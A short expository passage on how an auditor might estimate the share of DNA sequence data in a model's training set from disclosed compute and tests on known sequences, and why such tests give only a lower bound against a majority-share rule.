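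If the developer discloses how much computing was used, the auditor could get the total number of tokens read in training from that. Dividing 1.35 × 10^23 FLOP by six times the 15 billion parameters gives 1.5 trillion tokens, so 300 billion letters would make up at least 20% of the total. The true figure, counting all three passes, is 60%. Banaei and colleagues found that a document's effect on the model grows almost in proportion to the number of copies, so an auditor might also be able to estimate the number of passes, but nobody has yet shown this for DNA.

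The auditor can only test sequences it has, so the result is at best a minimum for the biological share. A minimum above one half would show that a model falls under a majority rule, but a lower one would not show that it falls outside the rule.
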